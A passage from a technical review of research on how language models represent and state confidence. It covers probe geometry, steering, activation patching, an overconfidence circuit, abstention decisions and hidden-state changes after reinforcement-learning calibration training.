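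They then compared the two probes' weight vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably keeps its likelihood of being right and the confidence it states in separate parts of its activation space. They describe overconfidence as a readout failure, in which information about the likelihood of being right is present but the model doesn't use it when it writes the number.

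Even if the single directions for accuracy and confidence are orthogonal, other directions could hold related information, so they also extracted ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 degrees for random sets of the same size. Deleting the ten accuracy directions from the hidden states left the confidence probe with 96 to 99% of its R². Deleting the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96%, so it lost a fair amount at some layers.

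Miao and Ungar computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average hidden state in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21 under the confidence prompt, but under the joint prompt it was negative throughout and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for a sign that it is doing well.

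The measurement does not establish that explanation. The joint prompt asks for the number before the solution, and the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, so the instruction had changed but the model had not yet written any reasoning. The +0.26 and −0.63 are also peaks from different layers. The +0.26 also differs from the ridge-probe result, in which the directions for the same two quantities in the same model were almost exactly perpendicular. How closely accuracy and stated confidence appear to align depends partly on how the researcher computes the directions and which prompts supply the hidden states.

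### Steering the stated number

The direction for stated confidence does affect the output. Miao and Ungar added multiples of it to the hidden states while the model wrote its confidence:

| Average stated confidence | Strong negative push | No push | Strong positive push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, mathematics | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| Mistral base, mathematics | 23% | 65% | 99% |
| Qwen base, mathematics | 29% | 66% | 93% |
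| Qwen base, misconceptions | 53% | 60% | 64% |
| Llama instruction-tuned, base model's direction | 11% | 88% | 96% |
| Mistral instruction-tuned, base model's direction | 38% | 63% | 90% |
| Qwen instruction-tuned, base model's direction | 39% | 88% | 99% |

Opposite pushes moved the model's reported confidence in opposite directions, which a general disturbance of the model would not easily produce. A direction computed only from mathematics problems also worked on other subjects. On general-knowledge questions, it moved average confidence from 4% to 76% in Llama, but only from 58% to 69% in Qwen.

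The last three rows of the table come from directions that Miao and Ungar extracted from base models and applied to the instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning had made the Llama and Qwen models state much higher confidence, but the directions could still control the stated number. Miao and Ungar take this as a sign that instruction-tuned models are overconfident because they read out the underlying signal badly, not because they have lost it. But these directions are for stated confidence, so the result doesn't show whether the accuracy information also survived instruction tuning. Testing that would require accuracy probes on both versions of each model.

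They also used the accuracy probe to set the strength of the push. For each question, the probe estimated the chance that the answer was right, and the researchers chose the push that would bring the stated number to that value. On mathematics problems, this cut ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen. The hidden states therefore contain enough information for much better reports. But the researchers used that information to adjust the number themselves, so the result doesn't show whether the model already has a weak connection between the two that training could strengthen.

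The two quantities were less separate in practice than the geometry suggests. When the model stated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply, steering the confidence more strongly made its answers less accurate. Miao and Ungar avoided this by having the model solve the problem in a separate run. They note that all these results come from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and may not hold in larger ones.

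### A direction for hedged wording

Models can also express uncertainty without a number, for example by writing "maybe" before an answer. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and used Llama-3.1-70B to score how uncertain their answers sounded. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states for the questions that drew the most hedged answers and subtracted the average for the questions that drew the least hedged answers. Adding the resulting direction to the hidden states made the answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them less hedged. The direction from one set of questions also worked on two others.

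Ji and colleagues say a single direction governs hedging. Steering shows that this direction is enough to change the wording, but doesn't rule out other directions that could do the same. Their averages also come from different questions, unlike Miao and Ungar's, so the direction may reflect how hard or obscure the questions are as well as hedging.

Hedging was only moderately correlated with semantic entropy. The average correlation over the three question sets was between 0.28 and 0.34 in the smaller models and 0.60 in Llama-3.1-70B. The lowest values were 0.05 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B, both on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. These two models also had the highest refusal rates on PopQA, 43% and 37%. A model that answers "I don't know" every time hedges as much as possible, but its semantic entropy is zero because its replies all mean the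 same thing. Ji and colleagues recognise this artefact of semantic entropy, which probably explains part of the apparent mismatch between the models' words and their uncertainty.

They then used the direction to add hedging to confidently worded replies with high semantic entropy. With Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.69 and confident wrong answers fell from 40% of replies to 26%. Pushes of the same strength in random directions raised the correlation only to 0.45 and reduced confident wrong answers to 35%. On TriviaQA, the advantage over random directions was much smaller. Confident wrong answers fell from 23.3% to 19.0% with the hedging direction and to 20.1% with random ones.

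### What near-orthogonal probes can show

Miao and Ungar's cosine of less than 0.04 is weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms than it appears, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.017 for the 3,584-dimensional hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B.

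Noise in the fitted probes also pulls their cosine towards zero. If two probes estimate the same direction, but independent fitting errors leave each with a cosine of only 0.2 with it, their expected cosine with each other is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Both could still predict well if the hidden states vary little in the directions of those errors.

Cosine similarity also ignores correlations between activations. For two probes with weight vectors w₁ and w₂, the correlation between their predictions is

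w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which describes how the activations vary together. Cosine similarity is the same formula without Σ. Take two activations with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. One probe reads only the first activation, with weights (1, 0), and another reads only the second, with weights (0, 1). Their cosine is exactly zero, yet their predictions correlate at 0.9. Deleting directions doesn't reveal the overlap either, because removing the first activation leaves the second probe's input untouched.

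Miao and Ungar ran one test that would catch such an overlap. They tried to predict stated confidence using only the accuracy directions, and accuracy using only the confidence directions. The R² never exceeded 0.056. This is better evidence of separation than the cosine, but it may largely reflect the models' poor calibration. If stated confidence barely follows accuracy from question to question, information that predicts one can't predict the other well. A single mechanism could therefore combine a weak signal of correctness with a strong tendency to give high numbers for certain kinds of question, and the probes would still look separate.

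*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a similar pattern. The study used the hidden state just before the answer to predict both stated confidence (R² of 0.39) and a separate calibrated confidence score (R² of 0.58), and the two predictions were largely independent of each other. It proposes that the model has one rich representation with two partly separate readouts, each of which loses some of the information, rather than two internal estimates.

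Even probes for the same property can have low cosines with each other when they are trained on different questions. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained correctness probes on seven question sets with Qwen2.5-7B and found cosines below 0.5 for most pairs. In two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found cosines below 0.15 between correctness directions for science questions, biology exam questions and misconceptions. A low cosine is only weak evidence that two probes detect different things, since treating it as proof of separate mechanisms would imply that each model has several for correctness alone. Both groups do argue that correctness is specific to the task, and Azizian and colleagues support this by showing that probes with lower cosines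 transferred less well. They also found a cosine above 0.7 between two similar sets of factual questions, and a high cosine is good evidence that two probes detect the same thing.

Steering gives a clearer counterexample. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used three different methods to find three directions for refusal in Qwen3-1.7B. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but steering strongly enough along any of them made most wrong answers begin with the words the model uses to open a refusal. Directions almost at right angles can therefore control the same behaviour.

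*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.007 between a probe for a model's verdict on its own answer and one for how reliably it recalls the topic. Adding the verdict probe to recall reliability, stated confidence, the verdict itself and token probability raised the AUROC for predicting whether the model's second answer was right from 0.915 to 0.934. This is stronger evidence than the low cosine that the probe captures information the other measures miss. Identifying which information the model uses to state its confidence still requires interventions like those in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which traces inflated confidence to a small set of components.

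### Comparing probes with the words of the question

Seo and colleagues describe two cues, besides a question's subject, that let a probe predict errors without using any information about the model's knowledge. The first is the question's format, since some formats are easier than others. For example, guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. The second is incomplete answer keys. A key that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field marks other correct answers as errors.

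Ghosh and colleagues' question-only classifier used word counts, with more weight on rare words. They compared it with linear probes at 21 depths in the network to find where a probe first reached an AUROC of 0.65 and held it at the next depth. On factual recall, this happened early, on average 7% of the way through the layers, and the word counts matched or beat the probe in 9 of the 11 combinations of model and task that passed the quality checks. For example, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about obscure subjects, the word counts scored 0.79 and the probe 0.70.

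This result applies only to the early layers. On the same questions, the best layer's probe reached 0.86, and across all 11 combinations the best layer beat the word counts by 0.04 to 0.13. The true advantage is probably smaller, because choosing the best of 21 depths favours the probe and the quality checks required a probe to beat the word counts somewhere. The gap was larger on grade-school mathematics, where word counts scored between 0.50 and 0.63 and the best probes between 0.68 and 0.75, though all these probes measure settledness rather than correctness.

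If a classifier that uses only word counts predicts as accurately as a probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has worked out anything about its own knowledge. The probe may still detect more than the wording, because a real internal estimate could rank the questions equally well. But the match shows how accurate a predictor can be without such an estimate, as the small text encoder of Seo and colleagues also did. The word-count classifier learned from a record of the model's behaviour, and a model in confidence training gets a similar record through its labels or rewards.

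Probes trained to predict correctness outperform classifiers that use only the question by very different margins in different models. Kazei compared such probes with the best of several question-only classifiers. On PopQA, the probe was more accurate by 4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 6 points in Qwen3-4B and 25 points in Llama 3.2 3B. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model. Kazei points to Llama's later training, in which Meta taught its models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. If that is the cause, teaching a model when to refuse can make correctness easier to read from its hidden states, even if that training includes no confidence numbers. But the two model families differ in many other ways that could also explain the result.

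Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used a stricter baseline that combined the question, the model's answer, token probabilities and agreement between samples. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 in Llama-3.1-8B. When the models had to recall the identifiers of security weaknesses, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 in Qwen, which left little room for improvement. Token probabilities and sampling agreement also measure internal uncertainty, so small gains suggest that hidden states mostly duplicate that information, not that the models lack internal uncertainty.

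The evidence for probes is stronger in mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted success from hidden states before the model began its answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.84 over three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 0.64 for word counts. Results on programming were mixed, and word counts did slightly better for one 7-billion-parameter model. On contest problems, the probes predicted the failures of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did, so they were not just picking up what people find hard. They could still have been detecting the types of problem this model tends to fail, which a substitute could also learn.

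Comparing two answers to the same question rules out every cue that comes from the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison in models that run the same layers several times. Early in the models' reasoning, hidden states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty when the test compared answers to different questions, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Probes that read only the prompt, including Miao and Ungar's, can't detect these differences because the model hasn't started its answer. Kale also found that probes reading the hidden states after the solution had lower calibration error at most layers than probes reading them before it. Confidence training in which the model gives the number after the answer can therefore use information that isn't available beforehand.

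## What causes the stated number inside the model

Several groups have changed the hidden states of open models to see what drives the confidence number a model states and related decisions. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters, and none had special training to report confidence. The groups found that the stated number has a real cause inside the model, but it is less clear that this cause is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

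### Two hypotheses about timing

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tests two hypotheses about when a model evaluates its answer. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer only when prompted for a rating, by looking back at the question and answer. Under the cached-retrieval hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer right after writing it, stores the result in its hidden states, and retrieves that result when prompted for a rating.

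The researchers could separate these because each token position in a language model can use information from earlier positions, through a mechanism called attention, but not from later ones. The prompt contained the question, the model's own answer and a line break, followed by a request for one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:". At the line break, which the researchers call the post-answer newline, the model has not yet processed the request. If the hidden state there influences the rating, the model evaluated the answer before it processed the request. The final colon, just before the model writes its rating, is the confidence colon.

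Most of the experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on trivia questions. It answered 77% of them correctly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. It gave both high and low confidence values, unlike the small models that nearly always give 95%.

### From the answer to the number

The researchers first built a steering direction by averaging the newline's hidden state over 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average over 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the direction reflects differences in stated confidence rather than correctness. Adding it at the newline raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. A direction found in the same way for the confidence colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. As a control, the researchers also steered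 at the token right after the newline, which had no effect.

The researchers then used activation patching. They erased the answer by replacing its tokens' input vectors with averages from other questions, and the rating dropped to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and layer, leaving everything else damaged. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered nothing (−1.4%). Restoring the colon in the late layers recovered almost all of it, as expected, because the model produces its output directly from that position.

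Patching tests whether a hidden state is enough to produce an effect. To test whether the state is also necessary, the researchers used noising, which replaces it with an average over many questions. Noising the state at the newline only partly disrupted the rating, so the model has other copies of the information or other ways of producing the number.

The newline might also store what the answer says, leaving the model to judge it later. To check this, the researchers swapped newline states between questions. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence one. The effect peaked at layer 26 and was larger than when the two questions had similar ratings. This is good evidence that the newline carries information that sets the level of confidence. But the researchers matched the pairs by length,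 not topic, so this information could include how obscure the subject is.

Finally, the researchers cut attention between particular positions and counted how often the model's preferred rating changed. They used the original prompt and a much shorter one that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Connection cut | Prompt | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Colon can't read the question or answer | short | about 10% |
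| Colon can't read the control token | short | about 10% |
| Colon can't read the newline | short | up to 21% |
| Newline can't read the answer | short | about 20% |
| No later token can read the newline | long | 20% |
| No later token can read the end of the answer | long | 50% |
| Same, but the newline still can | long | 20% |
| No later token can read any of the answer | long | 70% |
| Same, but the newline still can | long | 40% |

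In the short prompt, information from the answer moves to the newline token at layers 22 to 28, then from the newline to the colon at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the colon's direct attention to the question and answer has no more effect than blocking its attention to the control token. The researchers conclude that this rules out the just-in-time hypothesis.

The long prompt gives the model more room to evaluate its answer after writing it. More than a hundred tokens of instructions separate the newline from the colon, and the model could evaluate the answer while processing them. These tokens probably also pass information from the newline to the colon, since cutting the direct link between the two had no effect. Allowing only the newline to attend to the answer changed 40% of ratings, which suggests that later tokens normally attend to it too. The researchers describe cached retrieval as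 the dominant route but not the only one.

It is also uncertain how automatic the early evaluation is. The prompt opens with a statement that the model will see a question and its own earlier answer. A model trained on many such prompts may predict that a request to judge the answer will follow.

The main findings held for a 0 to 100 scale, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for Qwen2.5-7B, where steering had a weaker effect. They held only partly for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. Patching and swapping the newline state still changed its rating, but noising that state did not. Probes read the model's confidence more accurately as the written reasoning progressed, and by the end they were about as accurate as at the newline. The colon can therefore probably get the information from the reasoning when the newline state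 is noised.

### What the stored signal contains

The researchers tested the simplest explanation of the stored signal, that it summarises how probable the answer's tokens were. Six summaries of those probabilities, including their average, minimum and variance, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The newline's hidden state at layer 40 explained a further 38%. In a separate analysis with a different penalty on large weights, the newline state explained about 75% of the variance, and the state just before the answer explained about 20%.

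Gemma computes the probabilities for the first answer token in the state just before the answer. Steering, patching and noising that state did not change the stated number. Gemma therefore mostly doesn't use the evidence it has from choosing an answer when it rates that answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* concludes that the model makes a separate and richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

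Most of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence comes from something other than token probability, but that doesn't make the "richer" number a better guide to correctness. Stated confidence ranked Gemma's answers with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.75 for average token probability.

### A circuit that pushes the number up

*Wired for Overconfidence* examines the last step, where the model turns its internal state into a number. Its main experiments used two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. For questions the model got wrong, the researchers reran the rating step with the correct answer in place of the model's own. They kept the cases where the model had rated its wrong answer highly and substituting the correct one sharply lowered the rating.

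The measure of confidence had to vary smoothly, so it was based on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. It was the average logit of high numbers (70 to 99) minus the average logit of low numbers (0 to 30). The correlation between changes in this difference and changes in the written number was 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

To find which parts of the model produced the gap, the researchers estimated how much each connection between components contributed to it. For each connection, they multiplied the difference in activation between the two versions of the prompt by the sensitivity of the gap to that activation. They averaged the sensitivity over several points between the two versions, because a component that is already fully active can look unimportant at any single point.

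The result was a compact circuit, a small set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. Keeping only the top 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced about 70% or more of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74 to 79% of the gap. The components that mattered most were in the middle and late layers. In Qwen they were mainly MLP blocks, which transform information at a single position, in layers 24 to 35 of 36. In Llama they also included two attention heads, which move information between positions. Most of the top components were the same on all three question sets.

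A control experiment in Qwen tested whether the circuit responds to correctness. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answer with four kinds of substitute:

| Answer put in place of the model's own | Change in the logit gap |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | −8.5 |
| Another correct wording | −8.2 |
| A plausible wrong answer | −7.7 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | −8.7 |

The model answered "architect" to a question about a man's occupation. Its confidence was lower, by about the same amount, for "politician" (the right answer), "priest" and "board game". The researchers conclude that the circuit produces confidence in whatever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is true.

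The choice of questions favours this conclusion, though. The researchers searched for the circuit only among questions where the correct answer lowered confidence, so they were unlikely to find components that raise confidence in correct answers. When they repeated the search on questions where the correct answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit that shared none of the top ten components. The model may therefore have a pathway that responds to correctness as well as the one that inflates confidence.

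The researchers then weakened the top ten components while the model rated its answers, by subtracting from each a multiple of its average difference between the two prompts. This greatly improved calibration. But so did Platt scaling, which leaves the model alone and passes its numbers through a fitted S-shaped curve:

| ECE | Before | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
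| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU exam questions | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

The researchers tested Platt scaling on half of each question set, so the columns are only roughly comparable. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering a similar circuit cut ECE from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA.

Relabelling alone can lower ECE this much, so the gains show that the circuit controls the level of stated confidence, but they don't show that it controls how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One result suggests that strong steering can make this separation worse. In Llama on PopQA, increasing the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. If calibration improves while the Brier score gets worse, stated confidence must have become less informative about which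 answers are right.

These results are compatible with cached retrieval, because the two groups intervened at different points. The Google DeepMind researchers found a signal that forms just after the answer, while *Wired for Overconfidence* covers only the position where the model writes the number. A model could store an evaluation after its answer and then add a general upward bias in its late layers. No one has tested both steps in the same model.

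### From internal confidence to the decision to answer

If a model has an internal sense of confidence, that confidence should affect what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this with four-option factual questions. The models first answered with no option to abstain, then saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning to be careful. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% on the full set.

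The probability GPT-4o assigned to its original answer, after rescaling to match accuracy, was the best predictor of whether it would abstain. The standardised effect of this probability was about ten times that of the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easily a search could retrieve relevant facts. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when this probability was about 77%.

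To test for a causal link, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering it strongly towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering it equally strongly towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible causal pathways, attributed 67% of the change to probability moving from the abstention option to the real answers and another 26% to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

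The steering effect is weaker evidence for an internal estimate of correctness than its size suggests. The researchers built the steering direction by comparing two groups of questions, those where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining and those where the two probabilities were closer. The direction therefore partly represents answering as opposed to abstaining. The main route in the mediation analysis also includes the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains when that option is the most probable. Steering that lowered this probability would reduce abstention whether or not the model had become more confident that it was right.

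In all four models the researchers analysed, stated confidence also predicted whether the model would abstain, even after they accounted for token probability and difficulty. Stated confidence correlated with token probability only at about 0.3 to 0.4, and was worse at ranking answers by correctness. Whatever produces the stated number is therefore related to the model's behaviour in a way that the number's accuracy doesn't explain.

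*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, a workshop study, finds directions in the model's hidden states that track how uncertain its answer logits are on multiple-choice questions. The same directions carry over to other datasets, to stated confidence and to decisions about whether to delegate a question. Steering along them changes how often the model delegates. Removing them has weaker and more selective effects, so the model doesn't depend on them alone. The steering result concerns delegation, so it doesn't show that these directions cause the stated number.

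This need not conflict with the finding that Gemma's stated confidence depends little on the probability of its answer tokens, because a direction can carry over to stated confidence while explaining only a small part of it. The questions also differ, since Llama chose among listed options and Gemma mostly wrote free-form answers.

### The commitment account

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) proposes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. In the experiment, a model answers a question and then rates its confidence in a separate prompt, which doesn't mention the choice that follows. The model then sees its answer again and either commits to showing it to a user or abstains.

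Kumaran measured how well the rating predicted correctness and how well it predicted the model's decision to answer or abstain. In four models without written reasoning, ratings on the ten-class scale predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. The gap averaged 0.16 across all the tests of stated confidence, which included four reasoning models, two rating formats and two abstention prompts. Calibrated token probability predicted the decision and correctness about equally well. In the models without reasoning, it also predicted correctness better than the ten-class ratings did (0.62 to 0.80, against 0.53 to 0.65).

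A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model commits whenever its confidence exceeds 60%. Its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, but it would predict correctness only as well as the estimate allowed. To deal with this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict and tested what was left. If stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran argues, only measurement noise would remain, and it would predict neither outcome. The remainder still predicted the decision but not correctness:

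| AUROC | Answer is right | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Probes after the question, Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Probes after the answer, Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.94 |

The first two rows are medians over the eight combinations, and the last two come from linear probes on hidden states. The probes read the state right after the answer, before Gemma 4 saw the abstention prompt. At layer 38, the states formed two clearly separate groups along the decision probe's direction. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. The decision and correctness directions were almost perpendicular, but this alone is weak evidence that the two are separate.

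Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was perpendicular to the token-probability direction. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Steering along the part specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained. In Gemma 3 27B, the two directions were too similar to separate (a cosine of about 0.80).

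### Readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate

The argument from the remainder assumes that any noise affects only the report. But a model could use one faulty estimate of whether it is right both to rate its answer and to decide whether to commit. If it overestimates its chance of being right about who won an award, it will rate its answer highly and commit to it. These errors predict the decision without helping to predict correctness, so they would leave the same remainder as a separate signal of commitment would.

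The probe results have a similar explanation. The model computes the decision, so its hidden states could in principle determine it completely. Whether the model is right also depends on facts it may not have learned. Its hidden states would therefore predict its decision better than they predicted whether it was right, even if it estimated its correctness as accurately as it could.

The substitution experiment in Qwen doesn't settle the matter either. Confidence fell by similar amounts whether the researchers replaced the model's answer with the correct one or a false one. A bias toward its own answer would produce this result, but so could an estimate that reflects the model's internal uncertainty. If the model assigns a high probability to "architect" and a low one to "politician", such an estimate should fall when "politician" is substituted, even though "politician" is correct.

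Token probabilities predict whether an answer is correct better than the model's stated confidence does. The model has already computed these probabilities, yet they explain little of the variation in the number it states. This is the hardest fact to explain if stated confidence is the model's estimate of being right, and it suggests that the estimate is at least a poor one. It doesn't show that the signal behind the number reflects commitment to the answer instead, because the model could be judging correctness from weaker evidence, such as how familiar the answer seems.

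A better test would change the consequences of an error while keeping the question and answer the same. A model should be less ready to commit if it is told that a wrong answer would do serious harm, but its chance of being right would stay the same. If its stated confidence fell anyway, that would favour the commitment account, provided that the prompt clearly asked for a probability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* comes close to this test by varying the confidence that models needed before answering, from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o was very cautious: when its calibrated token probability was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a required level of only 46%. Its decisions therefore involve more than comparing that probability with the required level. But the researchers collected stated confidence only before they gave the instruction, so the experiment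 can't show whether the stated number would have changed too.

### Where training could act

Confidence training could change only the last step of the pathway. If it just weakened the late components that push the stated number up, ECE would fall, as it did when the researchers weakened them by hand. The model would then report different numbers for the same internal uncertainty.

Training could also change what information reaches the colon just before the confidence rating. In Gemma, the state just before the answer contains evidence from choosing the answer, but changing that state doesn't affect the rating. If training taught the model to use this evidence, changing the state would start to affect the rating, making the rating a stronger readout of evidence the model already has. For models that reason in writing, training could also teach the model to use its reasoning text, since the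 information in Magistral was not confined to the newline.

Changing the evaluation stored after the answer would alter more than the model's words. Kumaran suggests that better reports may require tying this evaluation more closely to correctness instead of training only the words. In Gemma 4, it also predicts whether the model will commit to its answer, so changing it should affect the model's decisions as well as its reports. If stated confidence improved but the model still committed to the same wrong answers, training probably changed a later step in the pathway.

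*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* proposes that a model already has a weak ability to evaluate its answers, and that training connects this ability to its confidence reports and its decisions to delegate. If so, training should make the answer's uncertainty easier to read from the hidden states where the model reports its confidence. Testing this requires measuring the same model before and after training.

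## Hidden states compared before and after confidence training

Only a few studies have compared a model's hidden states before and after confidence training, all in models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their results are mostly consistent with training strengthening the readout of internal uncertainty. But most of the measurements come from the position where the model writes its confidence score, and a change in the output would show up there whatever its cause.

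### Confidence training in Llama-3-8B

The most detailed comparison is in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, by Guo, Gu and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3-8B to reason about a factual question, answer it and state a decimal confidence p. The reward was the same as in RLCR, 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. One passage in the paper describes a simpler reward, p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one, but that could hardly have produced the results. If an answer has probability a of being right, the simpler reward averages ap − (1 − a)p = (2a − 1)p, so the model would do best by stating 1 when a is above a half and 0 when it is below. The trained model instead wrote values such as 0.2 and 0.6 for most answers.

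| Llama-3-8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.345 | 0.358 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.869 | 0.403 |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 | 88.6% | 3.9% |

The first ECE in the table can't come from the same sample as the other figures. It is below 0.52, the gap between average confidence and accuracy before training, and ECE is never smaller than that gap. In the paper's other evaluations, ECE fell from 0.357 to 0.036, from 0.408 to 0.119 and from 0.647 to 0.133. ECE clearly fell a lot, but exactly how much is uncertain.

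The trained model's stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Stating 36% for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.23, while the trained model scored 0.166. The correlation between its stated confidence and the share of sampled attempts that succeeded on each question rose from 0.18 to 0.52. Relabelling alone would probably not have produced this improvement, because the untrained model gave similarly high numbers to right and wrong answers, averaging 0.93 and 0.84.

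A substitute based on which question set a question comes from doesn't explain the improvement either:

| Question set | Accuracy after training | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| HotpotQA | 36% | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| MuSiQue | 14% | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Natural Questions | 48% | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
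| TriviaQA | 68% | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Within every set, the model stated higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. It hadn't even learned each set's average accuracy well. Judging from these figures, it stated about 48% on average for TriviaQA, where it was right 68% of the time, and about 44% for 2WikiMultihopQA, where it was right 28% of the time. Pooling the sets lets these opposite errors cancel, which lowers the overall ECE. The model could still be relying on finer types of question instead of its own uncertainty, since each set mixes easy and hard kinds.

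The same recipe gave Qwen2.5-7B an ECE of 0.039, but that model mostly wrote low numbers, which suited its accuracy of 21%.

### The argument that training sharpened an existing structure

Guo and colleagues hold that Llama already had a weak internal structure for confidence and that training sharpened it. Part of their argument is theoretical. They approximate one step of reinforcement learning by the rule

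π′(z) ∝ π(z) exp(ηr(z)),

where π(z) is the probability of a complete response z, r(z) is its reward and η is the size of the step. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, and the same answer at 0.2 earns −0.04. One step therefore multiplies the odds of writing 0.9 instead of 0.2 by exp(−0.77η).

The rule only moves probability among responses the model could already produce, so, as Guo and colleagues prove, it can't create a right answer whose probability was zero. But a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so the theorem rules out very little. It also doesn't cover hidden states, since training could reach the same distribution over responses by adjusting the last layer or by rebuilding the evaluation in the middle of the network.

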